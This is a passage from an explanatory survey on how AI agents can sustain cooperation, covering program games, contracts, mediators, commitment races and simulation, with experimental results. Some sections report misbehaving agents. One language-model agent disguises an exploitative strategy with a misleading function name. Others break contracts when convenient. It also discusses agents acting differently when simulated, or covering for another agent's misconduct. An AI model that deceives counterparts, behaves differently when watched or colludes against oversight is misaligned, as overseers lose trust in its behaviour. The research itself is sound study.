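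The folk theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and neither does reading each other's code. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) describe two assistants, A and B, that have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A's user and 1 to B's, slot 2 is worth 1 to A's user and 3 to B's, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0.

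Suppose each side considers two programs. The stubborn one always picks its own user's favourite slot. The flexible one reads the other program and gives way if that program is stubborn; otherwise it also picks its own user's favourite. Let *r* be the chance that the other side submits the flexible program. A stubborn program then earns 3*r*, and a flexible one earns 1 − *r*, because two flexible programs clash. Being stubborn is better whenever *r* is above one quarter. If both sides believe that it is, both submit the stubborn program and the users never meet. This can happen even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because each side has to choose its program before seeing the other's.

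DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate after such a clash, which the section on the dangers of commitment explains.

Some evidence suggests that good equilibria are easier to reach than the theory guarantees. Duclaux and colleagues let eight programs play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection pays 0 and cooperating with a defector pays −1. They found three groups of equilibria, with full, partial and no cooperation. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common, and every population they tried ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5 percent of populations did. But the researchers chose the programs, and rival firms would have far more to choose from.

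### What carries over to neural networks

Most current AI agents aren't programs of this kind. An agent usually consists of a short program that sends text to a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Reading the weights reveals little about what the agent will do.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one network can't simply take another's weights as input. The first network would need to be large enough to process them all. The second would then have to grow to process the larger first one, and so on. Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does, and a layer with only 10 units has more than 3.6 million possible orders.

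Comparing texts still works for two agents with the same weights and instructions. But agents that work for different principals usually have different instructions. The instructions may contain secrets, such as the highest price a buyer will pay, so the principals won't want to reveal them.

Simulation carries over better to large language models, since it requires only running the other agent, not understanding it. But an agent that can tell when it is being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to AI models that recognise when someone is testing them. Proofs carry over worst, because nobody knows how to prove what a large language model will do.

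Partial information can still help, but only if it is tied to behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information makes no difference when each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. In that case, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, apart from any that involve randomising over programs. Suppose two agents can verify only that the same company built them. If that company's agents can be instructed either to cooperate or to defect, knowing who built them doesn't make cooperation safe.

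In simulations with the same eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that the programs generally cooperated more when they had better information about each other, with some exceptions when they knew very little. The researchers see this partly as a danger, because an AI agent assigned to report another's misconduct would cooperate with it by staying silent. A supervisor may therefore want to limit what the two agents can learn about each other.

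### Language models that write and read programs

One way around these problems is to have a language model write a short program that acts in its place. The other side can then read the program instead of the model's network. Both sides still need proof that the program they read is the one that runs, which the section on enforcement covers.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* mentions a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs written by people received their opponents' source code. Analysing that code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

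Language models are better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked twelve models to read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time. It was still right 84.2 percent of the time when the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't relying only on the names. Newer models may do better.

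A simple calculation suggests this accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose a player cooperates whenever its model predicts that the other program will cooperate. Let *x* be the chance that the model mistakes a defecting program for a cooperative one, and *y* the chance of the opposite mistake. The other player earns 1 + 2*x* by defecting and 2 − 2*y* by cooperating, so it does better by cooperating if *x* + *y* is less than one half. If both chances are 12 percent, cooperating earns 1.76 and defecting earns 1.24.

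This assumes that mistakes happen by chance, but a dishonest player could write its program to cause them. The test also leaves out the most relevant ability, which is responding to another program's code. It measured how programs respond to a player that always cooperates.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played against each other. Each match had 10 stages. In each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played 10 rounds. The agents could study their opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other's current code as they ran.

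Some agents aimed simply to maximise their score, some aimed to do so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and others could deceive their opponents. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Cooperative, deceptive and purely self-interested agents all generally did best against cooperative ones. The deceptive and self-interested agents exploited the cooperative ones to some extent, but the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In the coin game, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It tried to hide this by giving a function a misleading name, so that the program looked like a simple greedy rule. Reading code is therefore less reliable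 when its author expects someone to read it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which agents would spread if successful ones became more common. In the coin game, the purely self-interested agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium itself. The programs used their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat doesn't require reading any code, and it can sustain cooperation only because the game has several rounds. A single-round game would better test whether language models can write programs that cooperate because of what they read in their opponents' code.

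Lin and colleagues used o4-mini to write programs in response to an opponent's code. The model revised its program after seeing error messages and a record of the game. In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best outcome. One game gave each player 11 for the right pair of actions but −30 for some wrong ones, and the agents chose the right pair from the start. They did worse when they had to collect food together on a grid. A few attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell towards the end.

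Nobody could gain by defecting in these games, so they test whether a model can read a program and coordinate with it, not whether it can make a believable promise. Program equilibrium works because the finished programs read each other's code, but here the model reads the opponent's code only while writing its own program. The finished program would not punish an opponent that later switched to defecting.

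### Learning to make commitments

Agents can also make conditional commitments without revealing their code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tests a procedure in which each agent first proposes an action for itself. All agents then see the proposals and decide whether to commit to them. If everyone commits, the software carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise, each agent chooses its own action.

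In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both agents propose to cooperate, each gets 2 if both commit. If either refuses, we can expect both to defect and get 1. An agent risks nothing by proposing to cooperate, because it can refuse to commit if the other proposes to defect.

The experiment used small agents that learned by trial and error, not language models. Each payoff was 3 lower than the one used here, which doesn't affect the incentives. Agents that learned with the new method ended up proposing cooperation and committing to it almost every time. When they had no joint commitment, they almost always defected. Agents that learned independently without commitments also ended in mutual defection, as did agents that could agree on payments to each other. Agents with a mediator came second. The next section discusses payments and mediators.

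The new method worked whether the agents could see how the others made decisions during training or had to estimate it, although learning was less steady with estimates. Seeing one another's strategies isn't enough by itself to produce cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which learning agents could do this but still failed to cooperate.

Another game shows the value of committing to several rounds at once. If both players choose the same action, each gets 0. If they choose different actions, one gets 2 and the other loses 1. No outcome of a single round benefits both players, but taking turns getting the 2 gives each player 2 − 1 = 1 over two rounds. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns.

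Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under this procedure too. If one agent always proposes to defect, the other can't do better by proposing to cooperate. Learning agents might therefore never discover the better outcome. To help them, one version of the method adds a training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no deal. Whoever trains the agents has to choose to include this penalty.

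With the penalty, the method also worked in a game with up to 10 players. Each player can contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If all 10 contribute 1, each gets back 1.5. But a player that contributes alone gets back only 0.15, so each player would rather let the others contribute. The trained agents agreed on joint proposals more than 99 percent of the time.

Unanimous consent is harder to get in larger groups, because one faulty agent can block the deal. If each of 10 agents independently fails to commit 1 percent of the time, about one deal in ten falls through. A lower threshold would avoid this but let some agents benefit without contributing. Suppose the deal takes effect when 8 of the 10 commit to contributing. Everyone then receives 1.2 from the pool, so the 8 contributors gain 0.2 each and the other 2 gain 1.2 each. Every agent would like to be one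 of those 2, but if more than 2 hold out, there is no deal.

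## Contracts with payments and decisions handed to a mediator

A self-interested agent won't commit to an action that leaves it worse off, even if the others would gain far more than it loses. It may agree if they share their gain. In game theory, a contract is an agreement to transfer payoffs between parties depending on what they do. It leaves each party free to act but changes the payoff from each action. A mediator, the third party described in the first section, acts for players who hand it their decisions and can make cooperation safe without any payments.

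### Making defectors pay

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The contract changes the payoffs as follows:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A player that defects against a cooperator now gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and one that cooperates against a defector gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, so it is now the dominant action. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses this example with 3 subtracted from every payoff. As with the penalties in the last section, any payment above 1 would work.

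Both players have good reason to sign, because each expects a payoff of 1 without the contract and 2 with it. Both then cooperate, so neither has to pay.

The players have to agree on the payments before they act. If they can only make gifts afterwards, a self-interested player gives nothing, and the incentive to defect remains. One-sided promises don't solve the problem either. Suppose A alone promises to pay B 1.1 for cooperating. B then cooperates, because it gets 1.1 instead of 1, but A still does better by defecting and ends up with 3 − 1.1 = 1.9. The total is 3, when mutual cooperation would have produced 4. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments that each player commits to separately won't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs therefore often require every player to accept a contract before it takes effect.

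An outsider with money can also promise the payments, and sometimes never has to make them. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a result by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz that this is possible when a game already has a suitable equilibrium. Suppose two firms each choose between data formats X and Y. Each earns 2 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y and 0 if they differ. If an industry body promises 3 to any firm that chooses X while the other chooses Y, each firm does better by choosing X whatever the other does. Both firms then choose X, and the industry body pays nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, so an outsider would have to pay each player at least 1 to sustain it.

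### Handing over the decision

A mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma could publish a plan to cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, and to defect for the one who does if only one does. Each player can then cooperate, defect or hand over its decision. The table shows player A's payoffs.

| | B hands over | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A hands over** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
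| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If B hands its decision to the mediator, A gets 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by acting for itself. B faces the same choice, so both handing over is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but a player never gets less by handing over than by defecting.

The mediator must defect for a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated for that player, B could keep its own decision, defect and get 3. Like the conditional programs in the last section, the mediator cooperates only when the other side is bound to cooperate too.

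In general, a mediator needs a plan for every group of players that might delegate their decisions to it. Ten players can form 1,023 such groups. But if all players are in the same position, the plan can depend only on how many of them delegate. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz's 2009 work on mediators found that players need to tell the mediator only that they are delegating. It also found that in symmetric games, there is always a mediator that makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and achieves the highest total payoff possible in such an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in a stricter standard, under which no group of players can gain by leaving together. This is harder for learning agents to achieve because the number of groups grows so quickly with the number of players.

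### What each tool requires

A contract has to identify who broke the terms. Suppose two agents clean the same stretch of river and the contract penalises an agent that stops cleaning. If the contract's software detects only that the river is dirty, it can't determine which agent to penalise. If each agent has its own stretch, the state of the river is enough to identify who stopped. Christoffersen and colleagues call this property detectable deviations, meaning that what happens next reveals whether anyone departed from the plan, and who it was. Without this property, the contract has to depend directly on everyone's actions.

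Contracts also need something of value that the parties can transfer. Money usually works between firms, but some things are worth less to anyone else than to their owner. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item to which its owner is emotionally attached.

Mediators need the power to act for those who delegate, and a plan that everyone knows in advance and believes the mediator will follow. They don't need payments or a way to assign blame afterwards. Some designs also assume that the mediator can see what everyone else is doing. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), each agent names a restaurant to reserve and says whether it delegates. The mediator sees all the choices but can change only those of the agents that delegated.

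Contracts with payments can achieve some outcomes that mediators can't. Suppose A can do B a favour that costs A 1 and is worth 10 to B, and B can do nothing for A in return. No mediator can make the favour worthwhile for A, because none of the available actions compensates A. If a contract has B pay A 5 for the favour, A gains 4 and B gains 5.

### Agents that propose and vote

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and mediators alongside two other ways to sustain cooperation, repeated play and reputation. They used four social dilemmas:

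- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as before.
- The Public Goods game has the same kind of shared pool as the game in the last section, but only three players. Each ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other by 1, until both charge 2.
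- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, it gets 0 and its partner gets 20.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. The actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1, so the models couldn't pick an action because it was called "cooperate".

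Under repetition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round. In one version they saw their new partner's recent record, and in the other they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

For both contracts and mediators, each agent first wrote a proposal. A contract listed a payment for each action, and a mediator's plan listed an action for each possible number of agents delegating to it. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. If the proposals were contracts, each agent then decided whether to sign the winning one, which took effect only if all of them signed. If they were mediators' plans, each agent decided whether to hand its decision to the mediator.

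Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can work in principle. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, a mediator or a contract lets the players achieve that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also allow this if another round is likely enough. These equilibria don't rely on threats that a player would be unwilling to carry out.

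The proof uses a mediator like the one above, which plays the better outcome if everyone delegates and the old equilibrium otherwise. Under the contract, each player that complies collects an amount *M* from every other player, where *M* is larger than anything a player could gain by deviating. If everyone complies, the payments cancel out.

### How well the mechanisms worked

The table shows the share of the possible gain that the models captured, calculated from the average payoffs. The share is 0 percent if everyone defects and 100 percent if everyone cooperates.

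| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
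| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best overall, although repetition beat them in the Trust Game. Contracts had their largest lead in the Public Goods game. Repetition may do badly there because a player that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player.

Cooperation fell sharply when the models changed partners, and more information about those partners made it fall further. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one with no record. They seem to have had trouble using the records, since in theory fuller records should help.

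Mediators performed worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its dominant choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". But contracts may not always be easier for weak models. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the players only need to settle on it. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve this game for GPT-4o and Qwen.

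The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to models that earn more. It starts with equal numbers of each model and lets the successful ones spread for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this eliminates the few cooperative models. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it eliminates models that fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them. This is encouraging, because competition between AI providers should then favour cooperation wherever a suitable mechanism exists. But the simulation includes only six general-purpose models. An agent trained to exploit badly written contracts might spread instead.

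The mechanisms don't seem to depend on goodwill. In their reasoning, the agents most often justified cooperation by citing their own payoff and what other rational players would do, and hardly ever cited social norms or a dislike of inequality.

Most proposed contracts were good enough to work. In the Public Goods game, 94 percent of them made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did. The Trust Game was harder. Every model except Claude wrote a suitable contract only 50 to 67 percent of the time, perhaps because such a contract must make a lone defector pay more than 10, compared with just over 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a group needs only one good proposal, and in most games everyone approved at least one proposal 70 to 90 percent of the time.

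### Who drafts the terms

The right to draft a contract can matter as much as the contract itself. Christoffersen and colleagues study a case in which one agent proposes a contract and the others can only accept or refuse. If the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts and everyone has full information about the game, every equilibrium without empty threats produces the highest possible total payoff. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a good equilibrium exists, but bad ones remain. For example, under their voting procedure, an agent can't gain by signing if the others refuse, so everyone refusing is also an equilibrium.

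The stronger result holds because the proposer can take the entire gain. Its payoff is

*V* = *W* − *N*

where *W* is the highest total payoff and *N* is what the other agents together would get without a deal. The proposer can't change *N*, so it does best by making the total as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *W* is 4 and *N* is 1, so A can get 3. It proposes that any defector pays 1.5 and that B also pays A 1 for signing. Both cooperate, and B ends up with 2 − 1 = 1, exactly what it would have had without the contract.

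This matters for rival firms, but not for a fleet of robots with one owner. The guarantee can fail if several agents make proposals, because an agent may use one contract to improve what it would get by refusing the next. A designer can limit the payments to make deals fairer, but this may rule out the best outcome. A proposer that doesn't know what the others would accept may ask for too much, like the buyer of the used machine in the first section.

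A mediator's plan can be just as lopsided as the unequal arrangement in the last section, which gave A 2.4 and B 1.2. B would still delegate to a mediator that followed that arrangement, because refusing would leave B with 1.

*CoopEval* avoided most of these disputes because a contract could set different payments for different actions but not for different players, and a mediator had to choose the same action for everyone who delegated. Even so, the players' gains under contracts were unequal. Averaged over the four games, Gemini without reasoning received 114 percent of the gain that full cooperation would have given it, while Claude received 56 percent. In the Public Goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, although its results varied widely.

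Outsiders have no say in the terms. The two sellers in the section on collusion could sign a contract under which anyone who undercuts the agreed price pays the other 8. Undercutting gained a seller only 7.42, so the high price would hold even if neither seller cared about the future. Unlike tacit collusion, such an agreement would be illegal, but the mechanism would still work. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues advise caution in using their research.

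### Contracts among learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested contracts on agents that learn by trial and error. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so self-interested agents leave it to the others and the apples stop growing. An agent wouldn't commit to cleaning for free, but it may accept a contract under which the others pay it up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes.

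In another game, slow cars block an ambulance at a point where lanes merge. Each unit of time lowers a car's payoff by 1 and the ambulance's by 100. Suppose three cars each wait 5 units longer, which saves the ambulance 4 units. Each car loses 5 and the ambulance gains 400, so the ambulance can pay each car 6 and still be 382 better off.

Christoffersen and colleagues ran these and three other games with 2, 4 and 8 agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total for every group size. Agents that learned separately, or could only give gifts, did far worse.

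Ordinary learning was less successful in Cleanup with 4 or 8 agents. Early in training, the agents haven't yet learned how to respond to a contract, so the proposer can't tell which contracts are good. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages, in which the agents first practise under random contracts and then learn which ones to propose and accept.

In nearly all of the more complex games, contracts using this method did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, and often much better. The exception was a two-agent game with so much space that the agents hardly got in each other's way. A single controller has to choose among all combinations of the agents' actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

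Despite these results, learning agents don't always make good use of payments. In the experiment on voluntary commitment from the last section, agents that could agree on payments still ended up defecting. Christoffersen and colleagues also made the task easier by writing the contracts themselves, apart from one number. In Cleanup, the agents chose how much to pay for each piece of waste picked up, but they didn't have to work out that waste was the problem. Paying for the wrong thing could backfire. If agents could also drop waste, for example, this contract would reward them for dropping it and picking it up again.

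### Contracts that leave things out

Real contracts never cover everything that might happen. Even 10 true-or-false conditions produce 1,024 possible situations. Economists call a contract incomplete if it has no terms for some possible situations.

Gaps in a contract can prevent a deal even if both parties are honest about their payoffs. Suppose A can build a data link to B for 10, and the link will then be worth 16 in total, a gain of 6. If the contract doesn't settle how to share the 16, B can wait until the link exists and insist on half. A would then get back only 8 of the 10 it spent, so it never builds the link. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

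Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a similar problem in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two agents cross a board of red and blue tiles. Each move uses up a chip of the tile's colour, but one agent, Red, has almost only red chips and the other, Blue, has almost only blue. An agent that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. The agents can promise to spend chips on each other's later moves, but one may benefit first and then break its promise.

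Without contracts, the six models failed to keep an average of 32 percent of these promises, either on purpose or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the small Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before moving. In one version, software recorded which tiles each agent would pay for and transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model read the negotiation each turn to decide whether the agreement covered a move.

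| On boards where each agent needs the other | Both reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in code | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Contracts in code and contracts in ordinary language both covered about 1.3 tiles per agent, when each agent needed 2. Agents with a code contract went on to arrange the missing moves, while those with an ordinary-language contract made only about half as many further arrangements, often because they believed the contract already gave them what they needed. The agents' overconfidence in the vague wording seems to have done more harm than the wording itself.

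This suggests a contract should make its gaps easy to see. A list of covered tiles does this, because an agent can compare the list with its planned route. But a list works only if the parties know in advance what they will need. Ordinary language can handle surprises better, as long as both sides trust whoever interprets it.

In a third version, the agents avoided having to list tiles by promising each other points for reaching the goal, but these deals were often very unequal. On boards where only Blue needed help, just one agent received any points in 39 percent of cases. Contracts about tiles were more balanced and raised Blue's average score by 68 percent without significantly changing Red's.

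The agents still missed deals that would have benefited both. Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points, but Blue can finish only if Red pays for one of its moves. If Blue pays for two of Red's moves in return, Red finishes with 75 points and Blue with 65 instead of 0. Red has to find a new route over blue tiles to benefit. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to plan the route and the contract together.

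The models in this experiment were not the strongest available, and each played only against a copy of itself, mostly once per board. But *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found similar weaknesses when language-model agents negotiated contracts that ran over time. The agents got less value from their contracts than a simple rule for making concessions did. They also left out provisions for different circumstances, although these are easy to write in ordinary language.

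### From small games to open-ended work

The agents in *CoopEval* did better than this partly because they had an easier task. They knew every action and every payoff, and a complete contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma consists of two numbers. They also did best in that game, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be because it is so simple or appears so often in training data.

Small games may also leave out influences that matter in real work. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites research in which changing the story around a game drastically changed a model's strategy, even though the payoffs were identical. A model that defects when its options are labelled "A0" and "A1" might therefore cooperate when the same choice concerns hospital supplies, or the reverse. Neutral labels make it easier to compare mechanisms, but the resulting rates of cooperation may not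 carry over to other settings.

The small games are more useful for ruling mechanisms out than for showing that they work. If models can't use reputation records well when each record is a short list of moves, they will probably struggle with thousands of pages of business correspondence. A mechanism that succeeds in a small game still needs a harder test, in which the agents have to discover what is worth agreeing on.

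Agents would also have to honor their contracts. In *CoopEval* and the experiments with learning agents, software applied the payments automatically, so no agent could break a contract. The agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* could break theirs, and did when it was convenient. The paper concludes that contracts between agents will need the backing of real institutions, because the agents' principals may also see a profit in breaking them.

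## When the power to commit makes outcomes worse

The contracts and mediators in the last section work only if agents can't back out of them. But an agent that can't back out will also carry out a threat or stick to a bad decision. The power to commit can therefore leave everyone worse off.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can either yield by swerving or stand firm. Player A's payoff again comes first.

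| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A stands firm** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action dominates the other, because A does best to stand firm if B yields and to yield if B stands firm. In one equilibrium A stands firm and B yields, and in another they do the reverse.

A player that commits first gets the equilibrium it prefers. If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B can get 1 by yielding or 0 by not yielding, so B yields and A gets 3.

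But B may also try to commit. Suppose each player must decide whether to commit before seeing the other's choice, and let *p* be the chance that B commits. If A commits, it gets 0 if B also commits and 3 if B doesn't, which averages 3(1 − *p*). If A waits, it gets 1 if B commits and 2 if B doesn't, since both then yield, which averages 2 − *p*. Committing is better if *p* is below one half. If each player thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will commit, it expects 1.8 from committing and 1.6 from waiting, so both commit and get 0.

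DiGiovanni (2026) describes a version with AI systems in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. CLR, the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies conflict between such systems. In this version, two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, and neither can verify the other's demand before making its own. A public register that accepted only one commitment at a time would prevent this clash, but the agents would still race to register first.

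### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could face strong pressure to commit too early. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents give in to a credible threat, even an unfair one, if resisting would leave them worse off, and they make threats whenever they expect them to work. All the agents would benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each gains by committing first.

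If A can predict B's commitment, perhaps by reading B's code, A is under pressure to yield to it even if B has not made it yet. So A may want to commit before it has thought much about B.

Agents that commit this early may choose badly. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each resolve to punish bullying but use different theories of fair bargaining to define it. For example, suppose they have to divide 100 units of computing power. A's benefit is proportional to its share, while B's grows with the square root of its share. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two benefits and gives A 67 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the benefit it would get from having everything, which leaves A with 62. If A has committed to fight for 67 units and B has committed to fight any demand above 62, they will fight over a difference of 5 units.

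Kokotajlo argues that even agents that become highly capable may make bad commitments, because they are under pressure to commit before they know enough to choose well. He isn't reassured by the fact that people seldom carry out devastating threats, since a program, unlike a person, can rewrite itself to guarantee revenge. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain, however, that the problem is a big one.

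An agent can try to make an opponent's aggressive commitments unprofitable. In Chicken, B could yield to a committed opponent only 60 percent of the time. A then expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from committing, which is less than the 2 it gets if both yield. This works only if A learns of B's policy before committing. If A has already committed, believing that B always yields, they crash 40 percent of the time.

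*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an agent should avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment, so that what it would have seen can't pressure it. But in Chicken, two agents that both refuse to look commit without knowing what the other will do, which is how they end up with 0. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now makes a narrower claim, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster. That would still be valuable when the agents disagree about only 5 units. The debate relies entirely on reasoning about hypothetical agents, so it can't establish how likely such races are.

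### Promises and threats use the same device

Suppose A threatens to attack B's website unless B pays 4. The attack would cost B 10 and A 1. If A can't commit to attacking, B can ignore the threat, because A would gain nothing by spending 1 on the attack after B had refused. But if A runs a program that attacks automatically unless the money arrives, and B can read the program, B will pay.

This program has the same form as the earlier conditional commitments that secured cooperation, which also harmed a player that failed to comply. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that aggressive commitments may become more credible, and therefore more attractive, when agents can inspect each other's decision procedures.

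B can protect itself by visibly committing never to pay, since A then has no reason to threaten. But this is another race to commit first. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, the attack goes ahead, and A loses 1 and B loses 10.

A platform could reduce extortion by enforcing only commitments that every affected party has accepted. B would accept A's promise to share data if B does the same, but would not accept a program that attacks B. This rule protects B only if A can't run the program somewhere else.

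### When the ability to simulate does harm

In the earlier section on conditional commitments, simulation helped programs cooperate. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some payoff to do so.

In the main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, including all her savings. Alice expects the system to defect, so she declines and neither gains anything.

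Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run a copy of the system and learn what it will do. In the best equilibrium, the company defects only 7 percent of the time. Alice simulates the system in five cases out of six and trusts it without simulating it in the rest. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting one player simulate the other creates an equilibrium that is better for both if simulation uses few enough resources and distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle. The second condition means that both players must do better when the simulated player can visibly commit first than they do in any equilibrium of the original game.

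Without this condition, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner keeps the money in an account with a four-letter password. If the first partner guesses the password, it ends up with 200 and the second with −10, but a wrong guess sends it to jail. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk, so the business goes ahead. But if the first partner can easily simulate the second's choice of password, it will steal the money. The second partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. Cooperation here depends on the password staying private, so the first partner would be better off if it could prove that it couldn't simulate the second.

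The ability to simulate an opponent can even hurt the player that has it without hurting the opponent. In Chicken, if A always simulates B before acting, B can stand firm, knowing that A will see this and yield.

These results assume that a simulation reveals the other player's exact action, even if that player chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) finds that in a simple trust game, the benefit of simulation disappears if it reveals only the probabilities. In Alice's case, the company could then defect 20 percent of the time. Trusting it would earn her 0.8 × $25,000 − 0.2 × $100,000 = 0 on average, so she would have no reason to pay for a simulation.

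### Replacing a costly conflict with a cheaper one

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a way to reduce the harm from a clash without predicting or preventing it. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions that principals give their representatives so that every principal does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the representatives play.

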